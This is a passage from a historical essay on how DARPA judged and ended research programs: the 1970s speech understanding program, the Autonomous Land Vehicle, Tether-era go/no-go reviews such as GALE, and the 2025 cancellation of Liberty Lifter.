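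He also said that people at DARPA had told him over and over that programs last only five years. Norberg replied that he had never seen this rule stated. If it was a rule, DARPA applied it unevenly, since it had by then supported AI laboratories for more than ten years.

### Heilmeier's reasons and Newell's

Heilmeier complained about AI research in general. He told DARPA in 2007 that the researchers sent him no reports from which he could judge their progress and no interesting proposals, yet still expected funding. He thought some of the research was fine but that it wasn't contributing to national security. So he gave the laboratories two military problems. One was to read Morse code and identify the sender, and the other was to pick out submarines from sonar recordings. In return, DARPA would continue to fund basic research. Heilmeier thought both efforts were reasonably successful and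 that each side had compromised a little.

Newell's memories partly support this complaint. Around 1970, DARPA told Carnegie Mellon not to submit proposals for two or three years because the money was already committed, and Newell says his department forgot how to write them. But the complaint describes the speech program poorly. The program had about 15 written specifications, a committee that inspected every site, and at least one contractor that wrote quarterly progress reports.

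The charge of having no military use was harder to answer. J. C. R. Licklider, who by then ran DARPA's computing office, described the dispute as it happened in a message to researchers at Easter 1975 (Licklider, 1975). He wrote that Heilmeier criticized the speech program because no military service had a project ready to take it over. Heilmeier's basic question, he said, was who in the Defense Department needed the work and would put up some money now. Licklider thought this undervalued basic research, but he conceded that his office had always had weak links with the rest of the department. When asked what $50 million of AI research had done for defense, most officials there answered "I don't know" or even "nothing".

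The same message suggests that Heilmeier was less hostile to the speech program than Newell remembered. Newell said that Heilmeier opposed the program "from day one" and tried to kill it for most of his time as director. Licklider also said that Heilmeier had been very cool toward it. But in the days before the message, Heilmeier had put speech understanding on his list of important things the office could do, provided the military had a clear use for it. Licklider's version is probably more reliable on this point, because he was meeting Heilmeier that week and Newell was looking back 15 years.

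Newell gave a second explanation for the loss of the follow-on. His memory of it was dim, but he thought he had heard it from Heilmeier himself. In this account, a congressional staff member killed DARPA's request for a software technology program, and Heilmeier wanted that program enough to fund it with half or three-quarters of the money set aside for speech. The speech proposal had so little money left that it was easy to cut again, and it never recovered. Both explanations could be true, since a director who has to take money from some program will naturally choose the one he values least.

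In either case the director made the decision, and the 1976 test had little influence on it. The steering committee had tested whether a machine could understand speech, but Heilmeier wanted to know who would use such a machine. He likewise refused to go ahead with Have Blue, the stealth aircraft, without the Air Force. But he raised the question of who would use the technology with the stealth team before anyone built the aircraft, and with the speech researchers in the fourth year of a five-year program.

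A kill criterion based on the 1971 targets would not have changed the outcome, because Harpy met them, but a criterion about use might have. For example, the study group could have written that DARPA would not pay for a second program unless a military service had agreed by 1974 to try out the first one's results. The researchers would then have had three years to look for a user, and if they found none, Heilmeier could have refused the follow-on for a reason they had known from the start. Even with such a rule, a director could still have refused it because he needed the money for software.

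### Was it a false stop?

When the funding ended, BBN had no other money for speech and stopped its speech work. Reddy collected smaller sums from other sources and continued at a slower pace, partly by fitting the software onto smaller computers. Newell credits this to Carnegie Mellon's loose organization, which let people move between projects.

The program's reputation also suffered. Newell says that speech scientists outside the program had resented it all along, because DARPA had arrived with about ten times their usual funding and spent it on computer systems rather than on the science of speech. They said so more openly once the program ended. Some contractors also complained about having had to cooperate, but Newell thought the forced cooperation and the final contest were a large part of why the program worked.

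The idea that later proved most useful came from Dragon, a Carnegie Mellon system that the program had already moved on from. James Baker built Dragon, which the university first demonstrated in April 1974, to treat speech as a Markov model, a network of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. It searched every path through the network for the one that best explained the sound. According to Reddy, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for the earlier Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower.

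Bruce Lowerre then compared the two designs piece by piece for his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities and searched only a few of the best paths. These choices suited the 1976 test, in which speed counted and a tight grammar already ruled out most wrong answers, but they were a worse guide to what would work with freer speech.

IBM's speech group, which worked without DARPA money, kept the probabilities. As KubeDojo describes, it estimated them automatically from large amounts of recorded speech, so more data could make the system better. Carnegie Mellon later returned to statistical methods, and its Sphinx system came much closer to what people had wanted in 1971. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* dates Sphinx to 1987 and describes it as the first system to recognize continuous speech accurately with a large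 vocabulary and any speaker.

DARPA had returned to speech by then. Charles Wayne, a program manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s and built the work around shared data and blind tests. In these tests, every team develops its system for the same task on the same recordings, and is then scored on new recordings that no team has heard. Teams therefore can't choose an easier grammar or tune a system to the test sentences, as they could in 1976. Hearsay-II's builders did run a small blind test that year, on 23 sentences, but not every team took it.

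The 1971 study group had already called for public data of known structure, arguing that nobody could otherwise understand the claims made for different systems. If the first program had fully followed this advice, its results would have been much easier to defend against people who thought it had failed.

DARPA's refusal to fund a follow-on was probably a false stop. Machines that understand connected speech turned out to be possible and useful, and DARPA itself began funding speech research again about a decade later. Heilmeier may have come to agree. After leaving the agency he joined Texas Instruments, where, according to Newell, he became a strong supporter of speech research. Hearsay-II also had some military value, because other researchers soon used its blackboard design to interpret signals from several sensors at once, a task close to the sonar problem that Heilmeier cared about.

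But the mistake probably set progress back by less than ten years. The follow-on program might well have spent its money on the wrong approach. Reddy described the group's next steps as Locust (a version of Harpy for computers with less memory) and versions of Harpy and Hearsay that would run on several processors at once. None of these would have restored Dragon's probabilities or learned them from data. IBM was already doing that at its own expense, and DARPA's decision didn't stop it. The clearest loss was at BBN, where an experienced team stopped just after finding out how much work remained.

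## The Autonomous Land Vehicle: research steered by yearly demonstrations

The speech program was already in its fourth year when Heilmeier asked its researchers who would use their work. DARPA chose the military uses at the start of its next, much larger AI effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Its showpiece was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot truck that had to drive itself farther, faster or over harder ground at each yearly demonstration. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, although it had done well at its formal demonstrations.

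*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. The two historians got into DARPA's internal archives but never received all the files they asked for, and they found better ones in former employees' garages and attics. Roland became a good friend of Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official who championed the vehicle, which makes the book's harsh judgment of the project more believable.

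### Three machines to pull the research

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, disagreed about how to organize the initiative. Kahn wanted to pay for better chips, computers and AI software, and find uses for them as they appeared. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he thought naming the final products in advance was almost futile. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for something as vague as a "technology base", and that definite goals would also steer the research.

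Cooper got his way, and DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. All three needed abilities that computers did not yet have, and DARPA expected that need to "pull" the research forward. The vehicle's vision system alone would need a computer executing 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time executed 30 million to 40 million.

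DARPA chose a land vehicle partly because the Navy already had secret research on underwater ones. Kahn had first suggested an underwater vehicle, which would have had no terrain to deal with. The land vehicle was meant for the Army, which put no money into it.

Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI, asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle could achieve and by when. Kelly found their answers much too cautious. "I took those numbers," he told the historians, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." After the researchers protested, Kelly compromised somewhat, but they still considered the final schedule too hard.

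They had good reason to be cautious. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes a Stanford University robot cart that was state of the art around 1980. The cart needed about ten minutes to plan each one-meter move. Outdoors, it could travel about 15 meters before it became confused, usually by shadows.

### What the vehicle did each year

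In August 1984 DARPA hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to build the vehicle. The contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for another 24 months at $6 million. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles*, by two Army engineers (Leighty and Lane, 1985), gives the schedule as of that October. The table compares this schedule with the results that the National Research Council and the two historians report.

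| Year | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h, with no obstacles | May: 1 km at about 3.5 km/h. November: 10 km/h on straight road |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding fixed obstacles | 4 km of road at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route the vehicle planned | August: first cross-country drive, in trials that reached 3.5 to 5 km/h. November: road driving at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles at up to 8 km/h |
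| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | Cancelled in April |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | – |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h | – |

DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration at short notice, perhaps to have something to show during Congress's budget hearings. A video camera on the truck fed a program that looked for the edges of the road and calculated its center line. A second program compared the result with earlier images and plotted a path. The truck moved faster than its computers could process the images, so DARPA let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. It covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds and used its vision for 870 of them.

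In November DARPA allowed no blind driving. The truck had to take a sharp curve, turn around at a T-junction and come back. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects ahead. The truck passed, although its behavior was often erratic.

By 1986 the project was behind schedule, and the truck was driving at half the planned speed. No formal demonstration required it to avoid obstacles until November 1987, when the engineers put plastic trash cans in the road. DARPA had evidently relaxed the schedule rather than treat the delay as a failure.

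The first cross-country drive did come on time. A team from Hughes, another contractor, ran it as a test of its own software rather than as a formal demonstration. The truck chose its route from a digital map and steered around gullies, bushes and rocks. The result was impressive, but the National Research Council notes that the truck completed only about three-quarters of its cross-country runs over the following year. The team had also picked routes without small obstacles, because the truck could reliably detect only those at least two or three feet high.

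### How the contractor prepared

Roland and Shiman call what happened next "the tyranny of the demonstration". An engineer who has to show a vehicle to the press on a fixed date can either use a method that will work on that road on that day or work on one that might eventually handle most roads but could easily fail in public. The first choice is much safer, and with another demonstration due in six months or a year, there is never a good time to switch to the second.

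Martin Marietta's work fits this description well. For the first demonstration it bought nearly everything off the shelf, including a mediocre image processor that was immediately available and already familiar to one of the Maryland researchers. Preparations for the June 1986 demonstration began the previous December. In the last two months the team ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. The vehicle's engine wore out before the end of the year. DARPA also added a yearly preview of the technology, which the team had to prepare for as well.

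The road-following software illustrates the problem. Maryland's first algorithm worked in the laboratory, but on the real road it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. The replacement, which assumed that the ground was flat, was fast but inaccurate and failed on hills. A third version could handle hills but not curves. A fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the truck's computers, so Martin Marietta put it off until the second phase of the contract. None of these programs handled changes in light well. In the fall, the low sun glittered on pebbles in the road surface and interfered with the truck's road-following. One company's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company couldn't even test it in a parking lot.

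It is reasonable to start with a simple method and improve it later. The truck was also meant to let vision researchers from a dozen laboratories try out their ideas, and this work suffered badly. The engineers had little time for visitors. Their computers didn't run Unix, the operating system most academics used, so outside software needed a lot of work on site. After the first demonstration, the engineers concluded that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept."

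Dan Shapiro, who wrote route-planning software for the project, recalls in *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project* (2008) that one of his bosses told him to make the software "more AI-like" while another wanted "a more engineering approach". DARPA was also divided over this, and the engineering side won.

The emphasis on speed did further damage, because some of the hardest vision problems are best studied at low speed. In the same years, a German team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h on the autobahn, faster than anything on DARPA's schedule. Its system tracked the edges and markings of a very regular road, had no obstacle detection, and could be confused by shadows or puddles. A team could therefore have met all of DARPA's road speeds without getting much closer to a vehicle that could cross a battlefield.

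### Carnegie Mellon's slower vehicle

Ohlander had worried from the start that Martin Marietta would be too busy to test new research, so he paid Carnegie Mellon University to run its own vehicle. He did this partly to see "what a university could do with a lot less money." The university soon outgrew its older robots and built the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with room for computers and graduate students. Chuck Thorpe led the work. In its first tests the van moved at ten centimeters per second, about as fast as Thorpe's baby son crawled.

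One of the students, Dean Pomerleau, made the breakthrough with ALVINN in 1988. It was a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so nobody had to specify what the edge of a road looks like. By 1991 it was driving at more than 80 km/h, four times the best speed of Martin Marietta's truck. Networks trained on paved roads later worked well on dirt roads too, which the truck never did. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student rode from Washington, D.C. to San Diego in a later Navlab, which drove itself 98 percent of the way.

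This supports the historians' argument, since the more general method came from the group that was free to work slowly. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Carnegie Mellon had more experience with robots and ALVINN came too late for Martin Marietta to use. Carnegie Mellon didn't find a universal method either, and its researchers still thought in 1991 that no single vision system could handle every kind of road.

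The historians partly blame public demonstrations for Martin Marietta's failure to combine different laboratories' vision software into one system. Carnegie Mellon had no public deadlines, but it also failed at this task, which DARPA had paid it to do. After some apparently sincere attempts, the university decided that software from elsewhere was hard to fit in and rarely worked outside the laboratory, so it wrote what it needed itself.

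The order of the contracts probably mattered more. Martin Marietta started in August 1984, but some of the laboratories that were supposed to supply it with new ideas didn't get contracts until a year later, and three waited until 1986. The first demonstrations therefore had no new ideas to use. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, adds that a 1984 law on competitive contracting made this worse. Ohlander could no longer meet with researchers beforehand to agree on who would build what, because they were now legally competitors.

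Demonstrations don't always distort research. With one of the naval planning systems, tuning the software to the test also meant tuning it to the job. DARPA installed the system next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers tried out each version and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 the system could complete some planning tasks in as little as 90 minutes, down from 15 hours.

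The truck may even have helped its rival, the Navlab. Roland and Shiman describe the truck as a lightning rod that drew the attention of Congress and the press, while the university vehicles could try risky ideas and fail quietly. The truck also helped Cooper sell the initiative, under which DARPA's yearly budget for computer vision research rose from $2 or $3 million to $8 or $9 million, and the Navlab might not have existed without that funding.

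### Who ended the project

On November 6, 1987, the day after the trash-can demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to combine for the next demonstration. Kanade was not a neutral critic, because he helped run the rival vehicle, but the company's record supports his criticism.

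DARPA followed the panel's advice and dropped the remaining milestones. When the second phase began in March 1988, the truck became a shared test vehicle for vision researchers. Few wanted to use it, and most preferred to take images from its sensors back to their own laboratories. This was poor value for $3 million to $4 million a year, plus another $2 million for related work.

The computing office also got a new director that November. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, replaced Saul Amarel, who had believed in using applications to focus research. Schwartz thought a funder should wait for a promising opportunity, as a surfer waits for a good wave, and that DARPA had been swimming against the current toward machine intelligence. He thought AI lacked the computing power and basic ideas it needed. DARPA's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to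 less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz eliminated the truck's funding but raised the Navlab's.

Kelly left DARPA in April 1988, and the agency cancelled the truck within days. The Army didn't try to save it. Leighty and Lane had written in 1985 that Army users wanted robotic vehicles, but the Army still had no formal requirement for a robotic combat vehicle. One officer complained that the truck was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

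DARPA therefore ended the truck because it was expensive, had no customer and had lost its supporters. A failed demonstration played no part. The decision was probably right, since the Navlab was cheaper and more useful for research, but DARPA could have made it earlier. A kill criterion based on the 1985 schedule would have stopped the truck in 1986 for driving too slowly, which was one of its less important faults. A better criterion would have required the truck to follow a road its engineers had never seen, and moved the money elsewhere if it could not. Software that depended on flat ground and good light would probably have failed that test in the first year or two.

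### From the truck to the driverless races

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles within a few years, this time with the Army's money and support. The Demo II program, which began in 1992, used ALVINN and reached 44 miles per hour on paved roads, compared with the truck's 13. Martin Marietta built its own neural network for the program. Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, says its engineers also moved the truck's algorithms onto smaller computers as these became available.

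In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The vehicle that went farthest covered about seven and a half miles. It came from a Carnegie Mellon team led by William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the Navlab van. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford's car won the $2 million prize, and Whittaker's two vehicles came second and third. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, had taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2003. The teams also relied heavily on laser scanners, and Martin Marietta's truck had been the first mobile robot to combine a laser scanner with a color video camera.

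The Good Science Project suggests that the truck may have done more for the underlying research than the initiative's other two applications combined. This seems to overstate the truck's own contribution. Most of the people who later mattered came through Carnegie Mellon, so the races, which began 16 years after the cancellation, are better evidence for funding vision research than for the demonstration schedule.

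The races were also public demonstrations on a fixed date. But DARPA gave the teams the exact route only about two hours before the start, so they couldn't spend months tuning their vehicles to one stretch of road.

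## Go/no-go reviews under Tony Tether, 2001 to 2009

Tony Tether, who held the desert races, directed DARPA from June 2001 until early 2009. A race is a simple way to judge research because DARPA pays only the winner. For research that DARPA paid for in advance, Tether made go/no-go reviews a normal condition of funding. The reviews now applied to many university scientists, who were used to more freedom, and by 2005 some of them were complaining to Congress.

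### How often the reviews came

Critics put the interval between reviews at 12 to 18 months. The figure appears in a 2005 editorial in *Science* by the computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson, and in the briefing paper for a 2005 House Committee on Science hearing, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.*

This timing seems about right for decisions on whether to continue a project, but targets often came due sooner. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, first published in 2010, Fuchs found that researchers typically had six to nine months to reach a target. For example, a 2007 program on using light to carry data inside computer chips had a first phase of nine months and a second of two years, with milestones every six months.

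Sometimes DARPA wrote the targets into its call for proposals, and sometimes applicants proposed their own. Applicants probably know best what is realistic. They also have a reason to choose easy targets, although doing so might lose them the contract.

Managers had more freedom than performers. Jackel, who ran robotics programs under Tether, recalls in *Program Management at DARPA* (2019) that Tether made the final decision on whether to start them. After that, Jackel reported to upper management only about once a year.

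### The GALE translation program

Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), a well-documented example, aimed to produce software that could translate Arabic and Chinese news, broadcasts and web pages into English and pick out the important facts. Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation* reports that DARPA received 21 bids. DARPA chose three teams, led by IBM, SRI International (a nonprofit laboratory) and BBN, which had built HWIM for DARPA's first speech program. Each year DARPA could drop the worst team or close the whole program.

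To score a translation, human editors made the fewest changes that would give it the correct meaning. The accuracy was then:

accuracy = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of words)

In *Language Research at DARPA* (2006), Joseph Olive, who managed the program, works through a sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba. The software had called the city "penalty" and garbled the name of Al-Qaeda. The editors made 11 changes to the 33-word sentence, so its accuracy was 67 percent, even though a reader could not have learned where the killing happened or which group did it. A sentence of that length can have at most eight errors to meet a 75 percent target, and at most one to meet a 95 percent target.

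The table gives the published targets, which Roukos (2006) of IBM labels as go/no-go thresholds in a set of slides. The scores for BBN's team come from Bergstein (2006), *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*.

| | Before GALE | First-year target | BBN's first-year score | Five-year target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 55% | 75% | 75.3% | 95% |
| Chinese text | 55% | 75% | 75.2% | 95% |
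| Arabic speech | 35% | 65% | 69.4% | 95% |
| Chinese speech | 35% | 65% | 67.1% | 95% |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the yearly evaluations, according to NIST, but Tether and Olive then decided which teams would continue. The test relied partly on trust, because the teams received the material in June 2006, ran it through their own software and sent back the results later.

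BBN passed on text by less than half a percentage point, so a slightly different set of documents might have changed the result. Bergstein writes that the three teams together "largely" met the targets, and DARPA dropped none of them. It announced the decision three months later, when all three had already started on the second year's work, so any team it dropped would have had to stop partway through that phase.

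DARPA made the later tests harder. In the first year, a team could have met the 75 percent target by scoring 95 percent on half of its documents and 55 percent on the rest. The average would not have helped an analyst who got one of the bad translations. After that year, DARPA also set the share of material that had to reach the required accuracy. According to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, the third-year targets included 85 percent accuracy on 85 percent of Arabic speech and 80 percent accuracy on 80 percent of Chinese speech.

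### What happened when a team missed

Makhoul (2010), in *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III*, reports that BBN's team passed all four Arabic translation tests in the third phase but only one of four in Chinese, coming close to the targets in the other three. The team's results were still the best of any team in both languages.

A strict rule would have ended BBN's work on Chinese, and probably everyone else's too. Instead, BBN studied the documents that had failed and planned extra work on Chinese for the fourth phase. This seems reasonable, because human translators were also less accurate with Chinese than with Arabic, so the Chinese targets may have been too high.

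GALE had most of the elements of a kill criterion, including thresholds, dates and two named people who decided. But a missed target allowed Tether to drop a team without requiring him to. The final goal also changed. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, later reported it as 85 to 95 percent accuracy in 90 to 95 percent of documents.

The threat probably still had an effect. Makhoul, who led BBN's team, called being dropped "unthinkable" in The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*, and a colleague said many of the team would answer an email at 3 a.m.

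### The complaint from universities

In April 2005 the *New York Times* reported that DARPA was cutting open-ended university research in favor of secret work and projects that would produce results sooner. Lazowska and Patterson's editorial followed on May 6, and the House Science Committee held its hearing on May 12.

The editorial objected to more classified research, limits on foreign researchers, and go/no-go reviews. The case against the reviews was that scientists who must show a result in about a year will choose questions they can answer in that time. University scientists told the *Times* that fixed targets discouraged exploration and lucky discoveries. The committee's briefing paper gives an example of what might be lost. Email and instant messaging grew out of a 1960s project on how several people could share one expensive computer, and a milestone for that project would probably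 not have mentioned email.

Not every veteran agreed. Robert Kahn had opposed building DARPA's 1980s AI effort around named products, but he told the *Times* that DARPA was under pressure to be relevant and that "times have changed".

DARPA's own figures supported part of the complaint. Its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the amount going to universities fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 percent of the total to 21 percent.

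### DARPA's reply

DARPA told Congress that most of the fall came from a few programs that had ended, become secret or moved on to building products. The table gives the university funding for each, in millions of dollars.

| Research area | 2001 | 2004 | DARPA's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 67 | 14 | Work moved from research to building supercomputers |
| Intelligent software | about 28 | about 8 | Work moved into military applications |
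| Information security | 20 | 4 | More of it became classified |
| Terrorism prediction | 11–12 | 0 | Congress cancelled it along with Total Information Awareness |

These four declines total about $100 million, slightly more than the overall fall of $91 million, so they can explain it without any effect from short reviews.

But DARPA's explanation also supports the critics' case. As a program moves through phases toward a product, companies take over from universities. University funding then falls unless DARPA keeps starting new early-stage programs, and the critics said there was plenty of new basic research to start. One example was a program on networks of small battlefield sensors. DARPA said the research had been so successful that further work became classified, and it planned to bring in defense contractors for the next phase, so the university teams could expect to lose the lead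 even though they had done well.

The figures also exaggerate the fall by an unknown amount, because they leave out money that universities received as subcontractors. Tether told the House Committee on Science that this came to about $75 million in 2003, across all fields. BBN's team on GALE later included researchers from MIT, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Maryland, and a similar count would miss their share of the funding.

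Tether's main defense was that DARPA still treated universities well. It gave them about $450 million a year directly, and its budget for basic research had tripled since 1999. He thought money had moved from computer science to projects that combined several fields, and that computer scientists felt entitled to their old funding.

Tether also challenged the critics to name research that DARPA was neglecting. "I see a lot of hand-wringing," he said, according to the Computing Research Association's post *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005). The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that two witnesses had no immediate answer. The association, which had a stake in the argument, disputed that account in *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005).

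The challenge is partly unfair, because nobody can name a discovery that hasn't been made. But researchers can name neglected problems, and in March 2005 a presidential advisory committee had already listed ten areas of cybersecurity research that needed more money. The House committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, sided with the critics and said federal funding no longer had the right balance.

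None of this isolates the effect of the reviews, because Tether changed several policies at once. For example, Leonard Kleinrock, who helped develop the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, turned down DARPA's money because he could have hired only American graduate students, not because of deadlines.

### Fuchs's interviews

Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, looked at what DARPA's managers did before and after Tether arrived. Between 2006 and 2008 she did about fifty interviews with DARPA officials, professors and people at large and small chip companies. She also compared the researchers' publications and patents, and spent three hours watching a team prepare its technology for a second phase of funding. Her study covers one DARPA office and four chip technologies, two funded in the 1990s and two under Tether.

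In the 1990s, managers often gave money directly to leading scientists. One manager told Fuchs about a visit from Jason Woo of UCLA, who had a two-point graph suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties predictably. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager told him. Woo faxed a third point the next day and received a small grant. The manager also gave IBM about $2 million for similar work, and IBM later invested its own money. Silicon-germanium went into mainstream chip production.

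Under Tether, large companies usually had to lead the teams, with universities and startups as members. In the program on carrying data by light, companies such as IBM, HP and Sun Microsystems led every team except one from MIT.

Fuchs thinks this served a purpose. Many companies had cut back their research laboratories, and the industry had split into specialized firms. A new chip technology might need several of them to change their products at the same time. DARPA made its teams present their work to each other, so competitors could agree on a direction. One industry interviewee said that "you have to convince your competition this is the right thing to do". DARPA also required the new devices to be compatible with ordinary chip factories, so that manufacturers could use good laboratory results.

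Another company's representative said the company planned only six months ahead and needed someone to think about the next ten years. The funding therefore seemed long-term to some companies, even though professors saw it as short-term.

This is good evidence that companies found the new arrangement useful, but weaker evidence that the reviews were useful. The benefits Fuchs describes came from the mixed teams and shared workshops, which DARPA could have combined with longer deadlines. The industry had split up before 2001, so its structure doesn't explain why DARPA needed to change then. The two technologies from Tether's time were not yet in mainstream production when the interviews ended, so it was too early to say whether the new style was better at finishing things.

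The new style may also have had a drawback. Several academics told Fuchs that they had shared an idea with a program manager and later found that DARPA was paying a large contractor to pursue it. Fuchs could not confirm these stories, but if researchers believe them, they will stop telling managers their best ideas, which managers need in order to design programs.

### Slow spending, and what lasted

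In September 2008 *Wired* reported, in an article that Fuchs cites, that DARPA had lost $130 million from its budget for "poor execution", which in Pentagon budgeting means failing to commit and spend money on schedule. Tether's methods may have contributed to the delay, though it is unclear how much. An agency spends more slowly if it waits for a review before releasing the next payment, or if its director personally approves every new program. Such cuts give a funder a reason to keep paying a weak team, because it may lose any money it holds back.

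Regina Dugan replaced Tether in 2009. DARPA kept the reviews, and GALE's yearly evaluations continued until 2011. It also kept the public contests, running an $80 million Robotics Challenge from 2012 to 2015. The application process did change. Jackel had to read perhaps a hundred full proposals and could fund only a small fraction of them. Later managers asked for short papers first and encouraged only the most promising applicants to write full proposals.

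## Liberty Lifter: a program cancelled for missing its metrics

In June 2025, DARPA ended Liberty Lifter, a program to build a giant cargo seaplane. That September, Stephen Winchell, the agency's director, said the program had failed to meet its metrics, but he didn't say which ones. Outsiders therefore can't check its results against its targets the way they can compare BBN's scores with GALE's published targets.

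### A seaplane the size of a C-17

Cargo ships are slow, and large cargo aircraft need long runways. DARPA wanted an aircraft that could take off from the open sea and cross an ocean just above the waves. An aircraft flying less than its wingspan above the surface is in "ground effect", which reduces drag and saves fuel. The Soviet Union had built ground-effect craft, but DARPA (2022) noted that they needed calm water and maneuvered poorly.

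The main public targets come from DARPA (2023). The seaplane would:

- be similar in size and capacity to the C-17, a military transport
- take off and land in Sea State 4, and keep operating on the water in conditions up to Sea State 5, when waves can reach 13 feet
- fly low over the water for long distances, and climb to 10,000 feet when necessary

A C-17 can carry more than 170,000 pounds (about 77,000 kilograms), according to Military Times (2025). The range target was 6,500 nautical miles (Rosenberg, *DARPA ends Liberty Lifter wing-in-ground craft programme*). The aircraft also had to be cheap, so DARPA wanted to build it with shipyard materials and methods. These targets were partly provisional, because DARPA said when it launched the program that the first phase would define the range and payload.

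DARPA hired two teams with rival designs in early 2023. General Atomics proposed an aircraft with two hulls and twelve engines. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, proposed a design closer to a traditional flying boat, with one hull and eight propellers. In late 2023 DARPA restructured the program to tackle the technical risks earlier, and in early 2024 it dropped General Atomics and continued with Aurora.

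The schedule slipped. The original plan put the preliminary design review, at which engineers check a design before working out its details, in about spring 2024. Janes reported in 2022 that the first flight was due at the end of fiscal 2027. By February 2025, according to DARPA's *Liberty Lifter* page, the review had moved to the last quarter of 2025 and the flight to fiscal 2029. DARPA nevertheless added another stage of work for $25 million, bringing Aurora's contract to $67.5 million. Defense Daily reported that this stage was expected to end in October 2025.

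DARPA stopped Liberty Lifter in June, in the middle of the stage and before the design review. It had spent about $98 million and built no aircraft.

### Conflicting explanations

In July 2025 DARPA described the program's end as a success. It told Rosenberg that simulations and materials tests had proved the concept "years ahead of schedule", so it did not need to pay for an aircraft that would only be a demonstrator. Christopher Kent, the program manager, said that "the physics make sense" and that shipyard methods could produce such an aircraft. But Everstine reported in *DARPA Ends Liberty Lifter Program* that the agency had decided that building the aircraft was "not cost-effective or feasible".

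Winchell gave a different account at an aerospace conference in September. According to Aerospace America, he said that manufacturing and "a lot of the other parts of the program" were "harder than we thought". GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025) quotes him as saying the program failed for the right reasons, including "bumping into the limits of physics".

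The claim to be years ahead of schedule is hard to believe, since the design review was about a year and a half late. Winchell's account is more plausible on manufacturing, and Kent's July statement partly supports it. DARPA said then that combining shipyard construction with aircraft certification needed more work. An aircraft that is cheap to build but can't be certified as safe to fly would not have met the program's goals. These statements probably mean that the shape worked in simulation but the cheap construction method did not yet work well enough, though nobody at DARPA has explained how Kent's remark about physics fits with Winchell's.

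### What outsiders cannot check

The aircraft never flew, so it can't have missed its targets for waves, range or altitude in flight tests. The missed metrics must have concerned the design, the test pieces or the projected cost. DARPA's public descriptions give no maximum price, no required strength for the materials and no score that would have ended the program, so outsiders can't tell how badly it missed or whether DARPA had set the threshold in advance.

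It is also unclear who made the decision. Winchell had become director only in May, a month before the program ended. He says he encourages managers to make such decisions themselves. "Ideally, people cancel their own programs," he told the conference, and hand the money back for something better. He would also like each manager to run several programs, which would make losing one easier to accept. But Kent's July statement defends the design and does not suggest that he had asked to stop.

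A kill criterion for Liberty Lifter could have tested its main gamble, cheap construction. For example, DARPA could have written that it would not build the aircraft unless sample sections met certification standards by spring 2024, at a projected price below a fixed limit. If the sections had failed, the program would have ended a year earlier, before the $25 million extension. DARPA may have had such a rule privately, but publishing it would have made the July and September explanations much easier to judge.

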